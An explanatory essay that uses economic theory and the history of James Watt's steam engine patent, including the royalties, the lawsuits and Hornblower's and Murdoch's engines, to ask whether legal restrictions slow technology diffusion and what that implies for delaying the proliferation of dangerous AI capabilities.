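# Did patents slow the spread of steam, electricity and software, and what does the answer imply for controlling AI?

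## How technologies spread and how law can restrict them

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a number of years. Economic historians disagree about whether patents slowed the spread of technologies that whole economies came to depend on. The best-known case is James Watt's patent on an improved steam engine, in force in Britain from 1769 to 1800. The economists Boldrin and Levine wrote in *James Watt*, an extract from their 2008 book against patents and copyright, that the patent "likely delayed the mass adoption of the steam engine". In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), Selgin and Turner had traced an earlier version of this view to a distorted summary of the historical record.

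Boldrin and Levine counted the delay as a loss, but some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) would welcome a similar one. They fear that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will use very capable AI models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they want time to prepare. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions which legal tools could keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. The history of steam is relevant to that question. If a patent held back the steam engine by a decade or more, law can slow a technology substantially. If the effect was small, there is less reason to expect legal restrictions to slow AI.

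### General-purpose technologies

Steam, electricity and software are the usual examples of a general-purpose technology. Under the standard definition, from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, many industries use such a technology as an input, it has a lot of room for technical improvement, and it makes research in the industries that use it more productive. The definition excludes the screw, which is used in almost every industry but, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power*, only to fasten things together. Software lets a computer do tasks as different as storing records, calculating statistics and playing films. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe electricity and information technology, which includes software, as perhaps the two most important general-purpose technologies so far.

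Technologies of this kind tend to spread slowly even where no law restricts them, because users have to rebuild their operations around them. Ding and Dafoe note that a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The main gains came after factories scrapped the shafts and belts that ran from a central engine and gave each machine its own motor. American factories took decades to make this change, according to Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) in *Deep learning, deep change?*. They add that when a technology changes fast, adoption may also be slow because possible users and suppliers of matching equipment each wait to see what the others do. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a patent held a technology back.

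### Three kinds of delay

"Delay" can mean that fewer people adopt the existing version of a technology, that the technology improves more slowly, or that it reaches other countries or dangerous users later. People on both sides of the patent debate switch between these meanings, even though evidence of one kind of delay is often not evidence of another.

Adoption slows mostly when a technology is too expensive or people can't get permission to use it. If the owner of an engine patent charges a high royalty, some mine owners keep their old engines. Fewer people then have the new engine, though its quality is unaffected.

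Improvement slows when patents hold back follow-on innovation, meaning later invention that builds on an earlier one. An engineer who has a better design but cannot use it without infringing someone else's patent may shelve it. Buyers then continue to buy the older design, perhaps in large numbers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two letters from July 2026 that show how separate improvement and adoption are. In one, 235 companies defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the other, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing progress at the frontier. OpenAI signed the first letter and its chief scientist signed the second. The two positions are compatible, because a person can want today's models to spread widely and still want the ability to slow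 the arrival of more capable ones.

One country can lag decades behind another in adopting a technology. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russian electricity production per head took until 1930 to reach Britain's 1910 level, and they blame a weak industrial base for the Russian military's failure to exploit electricity fully. Economists call the general spread of a technology's use diffusion. The spread of a capability to actors who could do serious harm with it is usually called proliferation. A technology needs millions of users before it changes an economy, but proliferation may become dangerous with only a handful of new holders.

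The delay from withholding a technology also has to be measured separately for each group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory that keeps a powerful AI model to itself. Each outside group eventually finds an adequate substitute through theft, independent development or a foreign competitor's model. In the baseline case, this takes sophisticated attackers about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. On these assumptions, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction, so the restriction would have delayed the defenders more. Commey chose the two averages as inputs and did not measure them. Nor does the result make release the better policy, because casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain the most from it.

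A delay can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) concludes that measures which raise the cost of acquiring a capability delay its spread for a limited time, and that governments should use that time to build safeguards and defences. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, rejects trying to stop the spread but also values this period, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

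### The adoption curve

On a graph, the number of users of a successful technology usually follows a stretched S. A few pioneers take it up, growth accelerates, and then it slows as the supply of people who still want the technology runs out. Researchers commonly describe this with the logistic curve:

N = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here N is the number of engines, users or units of horsepower at time t. K is the ceiling that N approaches, b is the date when N reaches half of K, and a sets how steep the curve is.

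The steepness a determines how many years a technology takes to spread. If p = N/K is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the formula rearranges to p/(1 − p) = e^(a(t − b)), so t = b + ln(p/(1 − p))/a. Since p/(1 − p) is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, getting from 10% to 90% takes (ln 9 − ln(1/9))/a = ln(81)/a, or roughly 4.4/a years. For a technology with a = 0.1, that is about 44 years.

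Bento (2013), in *New Evidence in Technology Scaling Dynamics*, fitted such curves to the total power of the machines built. Stationary steam engines in Britain and the United States took 61 years to go from 10% to 90%. Mobile phones took 17 years in the Nordic countries and Japan, where they first caught on.

Comparisons like this depend on the endpoints used. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) reports that the internet took an average of 16.1 years to saturate within a country, which is close to the mobile phone's figure but covers the spread from 1% to 99%. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the time between any two shares p1 and p2 as ln[(1 − p1)p2 / ((1 − p2)p1)] divided by the curve's steepness. The 1–99% span is therefore about 2.1 times as long as the 10–90% span on the same curve, so the internet's average is less than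 eight years on Bento's 10–90% measure.

The curve describes how a technology spread without explaining why, as Bento warns, but it helps show where a legal restriction could act. High royalties might flatten the curve (reducing a). A monopolist who is slow to start production might shift it to the right (a later b). A block on improvements might lower the ceiling K, because a better engine can do jobs that the old one couldn't. The 10–90% time measures only the first of these effects. If a patent delayed all adoption by twenty years and adoption then proceeded at its normal pace, the 10–90% time would be unchanged.

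Watt's patent is also hard to judge because it came so early in the spread of steam. By Bento's count, stationary steam engines in Britain and the United States took about 150 years from their first commercial use, until 1861, to reach a tenth of the total that the two countries eventually built. All 31 years of the patent fall near the start of that period, when there were so few engines that growth looks slow with or without a patent.

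### What patents, trade secrets and export controls restrict

A patent gives an inventor who publishes how an invention works the right to ask the courts to stop anyone else making, using or selling it for a fixed term, today usually twenty years from the application. The right applies only in the country that grants it, so a British patent could not stop a French workshop from building the same engine for French customers. It is also only a right to exclude others, and doesn't let the owner use what other people have patented. Watt, for example, wanted to use a crank to turn his engine's back-and-forth stroke into rotation, but James Pickard had a patent on the method. Watt built a different gear, and his firm switched to the crank when Pickard's patent expired in 1794, as Boldrin and Levine recount. Watt's gear was a design-around, a product that does the same job without using what the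 patent protects. If every improved version must contain the patented part, the owner has a blocking patent, and improvers need the owner's permission or have to wait until the patent expires.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, such as a manufacturing process or the trained parameters of an AI model. If the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, the law forbids others to get it by theft, bribery or breach of confidence. Rivals are generally free to discover the same thing independently, or to buy the product and take it apart. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but protection ends once the information becomes public. Companies often add contracts, such as non-disclosure agreements with employees or terms of service for customers, but these bind only the people who agree to them. Secrecy has a clear advantage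 over a patent for someone who wants to slow the spread of a technology, because the owner never publishes the instructions.

An export control is a government rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Whether a transaction needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Export controls can also cover activity that involves no shipment abroad. In American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", and a rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Patent owners can sell licences to whomever they like, and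 most want customers, so any delay a patent causes is a side effect. Delay is the purpose of an export control, and officials often use one to keep certain customers out altogether.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

The obvious way to test whether a patent slowed a technology's spread is to compare the years before and after it expired. Boldrin and Levine estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt's patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year afterwards. That looks like strong evidence that the patent delayed the spread of steam power.

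Much of that jump would have appeared even if steam power had kept growing at its old percentage rate, because a technology in the early part of an S-curve adds more in later years than in earlier ones. Boldrin and Levine's totals are about 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 100,000 in 1815. Steam power therefore grew roughly 5% a year before the patent expired and 7% after. At the old 5%, Britain would still have added about 2,500 horsepower a year between 1800 and 1815, more than half of what it did add.

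The growth rate rose, and the end of the patent may be the reason. But more cotton mills, cheaper coal or improvements in high-pressure engines could also have raised it, and comparing two totals cannot separate these causes. Boldrin and Levine think that rival engineers held back their inventions until 1800. If so, some of the later growth came from postponed work, and comparing the two periods exaggerates the lasting difference.

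The comparison does not show what would have happened without the patent. Historians have to estimate this, and they first have to choose a counterfactual. Watt might have received no patent in 1769, Parliament might have refused the extension it granted in 1775, or Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, might have kept the patent and licensed it cheaply to everyone. These alternatives could give very different answers. If the prospect of a long patent attracted the money that got the engine built, steam might have spread later without the patent.

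Researchers can estimate the patent's effect with more confidence by using a comparison group, such as engine building in a similar country or industry that the patent did not cover. If that group followed the same trend as Britain's engine building before 1800, they can subtract its later growth from Britain's and attribute the remainder to the patent. This works only if nothing else made the two diverge at the same time.

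### The kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show when, and under what assumptions, a patent should be expected to slow adoption or improvement, but not how large the effect was in a given century. Court and business records show what patent owners charged, whom they sued and which licences they refused, but seldom include inventors who gave up before consulting a lawyer. Counts and prices of engines and lamps help measure the spread, but they run into the counterfactual problem just described. Statistical studies of patents that courts struck down or governments suspended come closest to having a proper comparison group, though they mostly concern narrower inventions than the steam engine. Histories of state bans on exporting machines and skilled workers bear most directly on spread between countries, but there are few cases, each with its own politics. Observation of the AI industry concerns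 the right technology but covers only a few years, during which the models, chips and rules have all been changing at once.

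## What economic theory predicts

Patents can both speed and slow the spread of a technology. Sampat (2018), in *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation*, summarizes the standard account. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, because the owner can earn more than competition would allow, and it encourages inventors to publish what they would otherwise keep secret. Until the patent expires, however, prices are higher and output is lower. On this account, a patent brings an invention forward but slows its adoption. The account becomes more complicated when inventions build on one another.

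### Prices, royalties and refusals

A patent owner without close competitors gains by charging more than the invention costs to supply. Both the size and the form of the charge affect how many users it keeps away.

Consider an invented example in which four mines could each install a new pumping engine. Installation costs each mine the equivalent of £60 a year over the engine's life, and the fuel savings range from £75 to £600 a year. The patent owner can charge every mine either a flat £160 a year or, as Boulton and Watt did, a third of its fuel savings. A mine installs the engine if its fuel savings exceed the installation cost plus the patent owner's charge.

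| Mine's yearly saving | Left over with no charge | Left over after the flat fee | Left over after the royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| £600 | £540 | £380 | £340 |
| £240 | £180 | £20 | £100 |
| £120 | £60 | −£100 | £20 |
| £75 | £15 | −£145 | −£10 |

All four mines would adopt the engine if it were free. Two adopt it under the flat fee and three under the royalty, and the owner collects £320 either way. A mine must save at least £220 a year to adopt the engine under the flat fee, but only £90 under the royalty. The smallest mine does not adopt it in either case, although the engine would save it more than the installation costs.

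The royalty rate also affects how many mines use the engine. An owner with no competitors could raise the rate to 70% and collect £588 from the two mines with the largest savings, but would lose the third mine. Under a royalty, unlike a flat fee, a mine that finds a way to save more fuel with the engine has to hand over part of the extra saving, so it has less reason to look for one.

Competition limits what a patent owner can charge. In *The Battle Over Patents*, Haber and Lamoreaux (2021) object to calling patents monopolies because many patented inventions have substitutes. They cite estimates that patent royalties came to 3.4% of the value of smartphones sold in 2016, or 5.6% with generous allowances for missing data. A single monopolist owning all the patents would have charged about two thirds of that value. The royalty figures count licensing revenue, so they would miss any patent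 rights that companies exchanged instead of paying for, but they are still far below the monopoly figure.

An owner can also refuse to license. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, show why this can be rational for a single invention. If the owner already captures the invention's whole value, a licensee would only take a share of the same profit, and no fee would leave the owner better off. Refusal slows adoption if the owner can't or won't serve the customers the licensee would have reached.

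### Underinvestment by owners and users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled a problem particular to general-purpose technologies, whose value depends on inventive work by two groups. The technology's owner decides how much to spend on its quality, z, and each industry that uses it decides how much to spend on its own matching technology, T. For steam, z might be the engine's efficiency and T the design of a mill built around it.

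A better engine makes redesigning the mill more worthwhile, and a better mill makes a good engine more valuable. But the price of the engine divides the gain between the patent owner and the mill owner, so each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only part of the benefit. The patent owner therefore spends too little on the engine's quality. Mill owners then spend less on redesign because the engine is mediocre, and that lowers the return on improving the engine.

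A simplified example with one owner and one using industry illustrates this. Let z be the owner's effort and T the user's, with a total gain of z + T + zT/2 and costs of z²/2 and T²/2. If the two acted as one firm, they would raise each effort until its extra gain equalled its extra cost, so z = 1 + T/2 and T = 1 + z/2. Both efforts would then be 2, and the net gain would be 2. If each party instead keeps half the total gain, bears its own cost and acts alone, z = (1 + T/2)/2 and T = (1 + z/2)/2. Both efforts fall to 2/3, a third of the best level, and the net gain falls to about 1.1.

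A stronger patent does not solve this, because the owner and the user both need a large share to justify their investments, the owner in improving the engine and the user in rebuilding the mill. If the patent raised the owner's share to 90%, z would rise to about 0.97, but T would fall to 0.15 and the net gain to 0.71.

A further loss arises when many industries use the same technology. When cotton mills redesign their machinery, they give the engine's owner more reason to improve the engine, and those improvements also benefit mines and ironworks. The mills ignore that benefit when they decide how much to spend on redesign. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary market dealings may produce innovation that is "too little, too late". A general-purpose technology can therefore improve slowly even where nobody enforces a patent.

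### Patents that block improvements

How much a patent hinders later inventors depends on its scope, meaning the range of products that infringe it. Merges and Nelson argue in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* that broad scope does little harm when an invention stands alone. King Gillette's patent on the safety razor could make him rich without obstructing much other research. But in cars, aircraft, electric lighting and computers, each advance builds on many earlier ones, so a broad patent on an early version can give one party control over a whole line of development. George Selden's American patent, for example, claimed the use of a light petrol engine in a car, until an appeal court limited it to the kind of engine he had used.

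An improver who needs a patent owner's permission can often patent the improvement, so that the owner needs the improver's permission to use it. Both then have a reason to make a deal, but the owner of the original patent may hold out for most of the improvement's value. Merges and Nelson think holding out is most likely to cause trouble when the original invention contributes little and the improvement contributes a lot.

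Courts sometimes excuse an improver whose invention falls within the literal wording of an earlier patent. George Westinghouse's patent on a railway air brake, read literally, covered a better brake by George Boyden. The US Supreme Court found no infringement, because Boyden had departed from the principle of Westinghouse's design. Merges and Nelson approve of the decision but say that courts rarely excuse improvers in this way.

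Merges and Nelson also doubt that a single owner will develop a technology as well as rivals would. An owner who faces no threat can neglect promising ideas and still make a good profit, and firms tend to keep working on what they already know. Since nobody can tell in advance which improvements will succeed, it helps to have many people trying different ones. Merges and Nelson therefore want the law to favour competition in improvements, as long as it does not greatly reduce the first inventor's reward. They concede that their case histories are few and may be unrepresentative.

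Cooter and Hacohen (2020), in *Progress in the Useful Arts*, would protect an invention strongly against adoption, meaning its use to produce or consume, and weakly against improvement, meaning its use to make further inventions. Charging producers transfers money to inventors, whereas charging other inventors mostly redistributes money among inventors.

Both sides of the dispute over Watt's patent can agree that broad patents are harmful, as Langlois (2010) makes clear in *Intellectual Steam*, and still disagree about whether his was broad. Boldrin and Levine regard it as broad, while Selgin and Turner argue that British law kept it narrow.

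### How a patent can speed diffusion

An invention cannot spread unless someone pays to develop it. Estimates of how much patents encourage this spending are modest on average. Gallini (2002) reports that studies of European patent renewals put the value of patent protection at 15 to 25% of the related research spending. The effect varies widely between industries. Sampat describes a 1986 survey in which managers at American manufacturers said that 60% of drug inventions and 38% of chemical inventions would not have been developed without patents. In most other industries, managers thought the great majority of inventions would have been developed anyway.

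Much of the spending on a new product comes after the invention. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, lists products that took years to go from a patentable idea to a commercial product. Xerography took from 1937 to 1950 and the zip fastener from 1891 to 1923. Even a finished product needs marketing. Kitch gives the example of an automated system for washing dairy barns, whose seller would have to persuade the first farmer to install pumps, hoses and sloping floors. Without a patent, a rival could wait until the first seller had persuaded farmers and then sell them a copy.

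Kitch compares a broad patent to a mining claim because its owner can organise the search for improvements, much as a claim holder can organise the digging. Nobody else will invest much in improving the invention without first making an arrangement with the owner, who can then share what earlier searchers found and stop firms from duplicating experiments. Kitch thinks this makes research more productive, and that exclusive control therefore need not reduce the use of a technology.

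Haber and Lamoreaux see the main advantage of patents as letting inventors sell or license their inventions. Many good inventors are bad at running factories, and a patent lets them leave manufacturing to someone else. Selling a secret is harder because the buyer can't judge it without hearing it, and an inventor who has revealed it may have nothing left to sell. With a patent, the inventor can explain the invention openly and still have rights to sell.

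A patent also gives its owner a reason to teach licensees how to use the technology. Haber and Lamoreaux cite Victor Menaldo's study of Spanish steelmaking between 1850 and 1930, in which licences brought Spanish firms know-how that no written patent could convey. An owner who earns royalties only if the licensee's furnace works will send drawings and train people. On this argument, a country that refuses to recognise foreign patents may get a technology later, even though its firms are legally free to copy it.

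Publication of the patent itself is a weaker channel for spreading technology. Kitch points out that inventors often file years before they have a commercial product, so the patent may contain little information about how to make one. Haber and Lamoreaux note that if rivals cannot work out a technology by taking the product apart, its owner does better to keep it secret and can dominate the market without a patent. AI laboratories can likewise choose to keep their models' trained parameters secret. Abolishing patents could therefore push some inventors towards secrecy. Kitch thinks secrecy restricts output more than patents do, and notes that even a three-month delay adds up if it recurs with every successive advance.

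High royalties also encourage rivals to design around the patent. Kitch considers this wasteful when the substitute is no better than the original, but the substitute does give users another supplier. How easily rivals can design around a patent depends on the courts, as two cases in Merges and Nelson show. Ford made a cast iron with less than half the minimum magnesium specified in International Nickel's patent, and a court still found infringement. But a court found that later pocket calculators did not infringe Texas Instruments' patent, because their makers had changed the transistors, the keyboard circuits and the display.

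### Why bargaining can fail

If owners and improvers always made a deal when both could gain, a blocking patent would affect who profited from an improvement but not whether anyone made it. Merges and Nelson think such deals are hard to reach. An owner can easily offer every manufacturer the same licence at a standard rate, but coordinating research, as Kitch proposes, would mean writing a different agreement for each researcher. Merges and Nelson found no case in which the holder of a broad patent had done this effectively. A patent may therefore do little to prevent adoption while seriously obstructing improvement.

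Bessen and Maskin explain one way bargaining can fail. In their model, two firms can each research an invention, and success is more likely if both try, because they take different approaches. When there is only one invention to make, patents are usually beneficial. Without them, firms do too little research, partly because a firm may prefer to wait and copy. Patents can be harmful when each invention leads to another and a patent on one blocks the next. The patent owner doesn't know how much the research would cost a rival, so it may set a licence fee the rival won't pay.

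Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next invention and everything that may follow from it are worth £1,000. A rival's research would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, worth £200 on average. Nine rivals in ten can do the research for almost nothing and the tenth would have to spend £50, but the patent owner cannot tell which kind it faces. It would therefore have to cut the licence fee by £50 for every rival to make the licence worthwhile for the high-cost one. That would bring in an extra £200 one time in ten, or £20 on average, which is less than the £50 cut. The owner therefore keeps the fee high, and one time in ten, research that would cost £50 and be worth £200 is not done. If there were no patent and the high-cost rival could expect half of the £200, it would do the research.

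The rival does worse if it does the research first and asks for a licence afterwards, because it has already spent the £50 and the owner can ignore that cost when setting the fee. Bessen and Maskin compare the problem to oil fields, where several well owners share one reservoir and would earn more by managing it together. In one case they cite, owners had signed complete joint agreements for only 12 of 3,000 fields.

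Bessen and Maskin's result depends on high-cost rivals being uncommon and valuable inventions being fairly common. If most rivals had high costs, the patent owner would set a low licence fee and patents would do better. They also assume that an inventor without a patent still earns something, because copying takes time or specialised skill. Under these assumptions, patents increase research before the first invention and reduce it afterwards, so the same patent could bring the first engine forward and delay later ones.

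### Where the predictions differ

In *Markets for Patent Scope*, Sichelman (2011) traces Kitch's disagreement with Merges and Nelson to different empirical views of how well markets work. Several kinds of evidence could help decide between these views.

If high charges held back adoption, users who would save only a modest amount by using the technology should wait until the patent expires and prices drop, then adopt soon after. If substitutes kept royalties low, expiry should make little difference to the number of users.

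If broad patents block improvement, better versions should cluster after the patents expire and come mostly from people other than the former owner. Business records should also contain evidence of refused licences and abandoned projects. If Kitch is right, the owner and its licensees should keep improving the technology during the patent's term.

The clearest test of these theories comes when a court strikes down a patent or a government forces its owner to license everyone. Merges and Nelson's argument implies that follow-on innovation will then increase, especially in technologies where each advance builds on the last. Kitch says that compulsory licensing destroys the owner's ability to coordinate development, which implies that investment in improvements will fall.

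The two camps also disagree about countries that do not protect foreign patents. Critics of patents would expect firms there to copy a technology sooner and more cheaply. Haber and Lamoreaux would expect those firms to struggle with outdated methods because the technology's foreign owners have no reason to teach them.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to whether patents slow the spread of a technology, because patent owners and users also sue to improve their position in negotiations. Haber and Lamoreaux report that American patent litigation was far heavier between the 1840s and the 1880s, when innovation was very rapid, than it is now. Inventing a substitute to avoid a patent is equally ambiguous evidence, since it shows that the patent kept rivals from using the original invention but did not keep them out of the market.

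None of these tests fully measures the incentive to invent. When a court strikes down a patent, the invention already exists, so later events can show how much the owner's control had harmed other people, but not whether anyone would have made the invention without the prospect of a patent.

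## Court and business records on Watt's steam engine patent

Historians have found evidence of refused licences and lawsuits against rival engineers over Watt's patent, but they disagree about how much harm followed. Boldrin and Levine first made the case against Watt in a 2003 lecture and revised their account for their 2008 book after Selgin and Turner disputed its facts. In *Watt, Again?* (2009), Selgin and Turner replied that the new version still exaggerated the harm.

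### How the engines worked

In Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, cold water condensed the steam to create a vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. In *The Development of Steam Power Technology* (2001), Nuvolari and Verbong describe the engine as simple, robust and very cheap to maintain. But every stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted fuel. Coal mines could afford the waste, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which brought their coal by sea from Wales, often couldn't.

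Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, the condenser, so that the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold. His early engines needed only about half as much coal as a good Newcomen engine. They still used low-pressure steam and relied on a vacuum.

In a high-pressure engine, the steam itself pushes the piston and can then escape into the air, so the engine doesn't need a condenser. An engine's power depends on the area of the piston multiplied by the pressure on it, so higher pressure allows a smaller engine. Technics History's *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) compares two 24-horsepower engines. The high-pressure engine weighed half a ton, while the Watt-type engine weighed four times as much and had a cylinder three times as wide. But the high-pressure engine burned somewhat more fuel, and its boiler could explode and kill anyone nearby.

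Jonathan Hornblower's compound engine used the same steam twice, in two cylinders, before condensing it. The engine needed a condenser, and Watt's patent covered the best kind.

### The patent and the 1775 Act

Watt obtained his patent on 5 January 1769 for the usual fourteen years. It covered a method of "lessening the consumption of steam and fuel in fire engines", as people then called steam engines. He also had to file a written description of the invention, called a specification, and courts could cancel a patent if the description was too vague. In a 1769 letter quoted in Bottomley's *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* (2016), Watt mentioned adding drawings because he had heard of patents failing for lack of clarity. Yet according to *William Symington and James Watt's Patent*, a web page on one of his rivals, the patent set out a series of basic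 principles. Watt never built an engine worked by the force of steam alone, but the patent claimed one, as Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, points out.

Production had hardly begun when Watt asked Parliament in 1775 to extend his patent. He argued that it had not rewarded him adequately and that he needed more money to improve the engine. Parliament had not extended a patent by private Act for 25 years (Johnson, 2016, *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*), but it extended Watt's until 1800, seventeen years beyond the original expiry date.

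Boldrin and Levine write that the statesman Edmund Burke spoke eloquently against the extension as an unnecessary monopoly. Johnson found letters showing that Burke opposed the bill, probably on behalf of his constituents in Bristol, but no evidence that he spoke in the debates. Burke supported a similar extension for a porcelain patent in the same session. Johnson also found that the House of Commons rejected an amendment that would have given Watt less control over other engineers by creating a kind of compulsory licence.

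Boldrin and Levine think the extension was unnecessary, because Watt had already made the invention and the business had broken even by 1783. But the original patent would have expired that same year, so without the extension, Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, could at best have expected to recover his money just as rivals became free to copy the engine. He might still have invested, since a firm that is first to market can often charge more, and Boulton and Watt did keep their prices up after 1800. By contrast, Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, calls the condenser "an almost ideal illustration" of how patents stimulate development.

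### The royalty contract

For most of the patent's life, Boulton and Watt did not manufacture whole engines. They supplied drawings, supervised construction and provided a few important parts, such as valves, all at cost. The mine buying the engine got the other parts elsewhere and built the engine house. The partners profited from a yearly premium equal to one third of what the mine saved on fuel by not using a Newcomen engine.

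Calculating the saving was complicated because it required working out how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned to do the same work. Suppose a Newcomen engine would have used £900 of coal a year and the Watt engine used £450. The mine would owe a £150 premium and keep £300 of the saving, from which it had to recover the cost of the new engine.

Cornish mine owners liked this arrangement at first. Nuvolari and Verbong give several reasons why the owners came to resent it. Mines had to pump the most water in winter, so the premiums were highest in the months when the mines produced least. Owners also learned how much they owed only after the payment had fallen due. And from the 1780s, Boulton and Watt would not license the condenser to local engineers who wanted to improve the engine.

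The partners also became involved in running the industry. They took shares in several mines, sometimes as payment for engines, according to The National Archives. Technics History's *High Pressure, Part 2* (2022) partly attributes the Cornish mine owners' anger in the 1790s to changes in the copper market. When Watt's engine first appeared, cheap copper from Anglesey threatened the Cornish mines, which badly needed to save fuel. Once Anglesey's easily mined ore ran out, Cornish owners were under less pressure and had less patience with the premiums.

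Mine owners' anger over the payments is weak evidence that the patent slowed the adoption of Watt's engine. An owner could save a great deal with the engine and still object to handing over a third of the saving every year. Some owners were angry enough to stop paying, which brought the patent before the courts.

### The lawsuits of the 1790s

Some mine owners hired local engineers to build what historians call pirate engines, which used Watt's condenser without permission. Boulton and Watt watched their rivals closely. In 1791, the engineer John Rennie sent them a report on William Symington's engine, which he had examined at a Scottish mine. The main dispute in Cornwall was over engines designed by Edward Bull. Richard Trevithick, a young Cornish engineer, began supporting Bull in 1792, but by 1796 both men had lost.

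The validity of Watt's patent was uncertain until 1799. In *Boulton & Watt v. Bull* (1795), the four judges of the Court of Common Pleas divided equally on the question. The Court of King's Bench settled it in Watt's favour in *Hornblower v. Boulton & Watt* (1799), where all four judges agreed. One of them, Lord Kenyon, did not much like patents and thought that "great oppression is practised on inferior mechanics", but he accepted Watt's because he considered it a patent "for a manufacture".

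Kenyon's phrase bears on how much the patent covered. According to Langlois, Selgin and Turner argue that British law allowed inventors to patent only a specific piece of technology, not a general idea. On their reading, Watt's patent covered the condenser and left other engineers free to develop high-pressure steam. Nuvolari and Verbong think it covered every engine with a separate condenser and also engines driven by the pressure of steam.

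Selgin and Turner have the better argument about what a court would probably have enforced, although even a patent on the condenser alone gave Watt power over every engine that needed one. But an engineer in 1785 had no judgment to rely on when deciding whether to spend money on a design that a court might later forbid. He knew that Watt also claimed steam-driven engines, and that claim could have discouraged him even if it would eventually have failed in court.

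Court records also omit most disputes. Bottomley notes that patent owners and alleged infringers usually settled before a hearing, often with a licence. The cases that reached judgment are therefore a poor sample of how Boulton and Watt treated other users of the condenser.

### Hornblower's compound engine

Hornblower's engine, patented in 1781, is Boldrin and Levine's main example of a blocked improvement. They describe it as significantly more efficient than Watt's and as the basis for later steam engines. In their account, Boulton and Watt won in court because Hornblower's engine used a separate condenser, and he had to pay a large sum in past royalties and give up developing it. Another engineer, Arthur Woolf, revived the idea in 1804.

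Haber and Lamoreaux, summarising Bottomley's archival research, describe Hornblower as much freer to sell his engine, which he marketed to Boulton and Watt's customers for nearly two decades. He charged a third of what his engine saved in fuel compared with a Watt engine, which gave him a strong incentive to make it more efficient. Boulton and Watt collected royalties from many of his customers and put off suing, partly because they were afraid of losing their patent. By the time they won, the patent had only a year left.

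Haber and Lamoreaux wrongly date the first legal action to 1799. That year's judgment was on an appeal, so the case had begun earlier. The Hornblower named in the judgment was Jabez, who built engines with a partner called Maberly, not his brother Jonathan, who invented the compound engine. This is also a problem for Boldrin and Levine, whose account depends on the judgment having stopped Jonathan's work.

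The patent could still have hurt Hornblower by making his engine more expensive to use. Suppose his engine would have cut the coal bill of the mine in the earlier example from £450 to £360 a year. If Boulton and Watt charged their usual £150 and Hornblower took a third of the extra £90 saved, the mine would pay £540, compared with £600 for a Watt engine. If Boulton and Watt instead demanded a third of the whole saving over a Newcomen engine, and Hornblower still took his £30, the mine would pay £570. It would then save only £30 a year by choosing Hornblower's engine, and might not think that worth the risk of a lawsuit.

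Hornblower's engine was also probably not much better than Watt's. Grace's Guide says it failed because Hornblower did not use high-pressure steam, without which a second cylinder added little. Woolf did use high pressure, but his engines still lost out in Cornwall. In an 1824 trial, one of them did slightly less work for its coal than a simpler, cheaper single-cylinder engine, and Woolf himself went back to single cylinders. According to Nuvolari and Verbong, compound engines caught on in England only after 1845. If Watt's patent had been the main thing holding them back, they should have spread much sooner after it expired in 1800.

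### Murdoch, Trevithick and high-pressure steam

Boldrin and Levine think the patent did more harm by delaying the high-pressure engine. William Murdoch, who worked for Boulton and Watt in Cornwall, experimented with a high-pressure steam carriage in the 1780s. Boldrin and Levine write that the partners extended their patent to cover such engines, spent nothing on developing them and legally barred Murdoch from developing them. They estimate that this delayed high-pressure steam by about sixteen years.

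Murdoch's surviving carriage is a model no more than a foot high, and Technics History finds no evidence that he ever built a full-sized one. His employers disliked high-pressure steam and thought little of the carriage. Even without a patent, they could have refused to support his experiments. Their patent made a difference only if Murdoch would otherwise have left and developed the engine elsewhere.

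Watt discouraged other people from using high-pressure steam until he died in 1819, long after he had lost any legal power to prevent it. He had a real safety argument, because boilermakers had to rivet together many small plates of wrought iron, and the joints leaked. Larger plates and more precise tools solved this problem only in the decades around 1800. Steam also escaped past Watt's pistons, and Andrew Carnegie's biography of Watt, in the chapter *Second Patent*, gives this as the chief reason he could not use high pressure. After one of Trevithick's boilers exploded unattended in 1803, he fitted his engines with two safety valves and a plug that would blow out if the boiler ran low on water.

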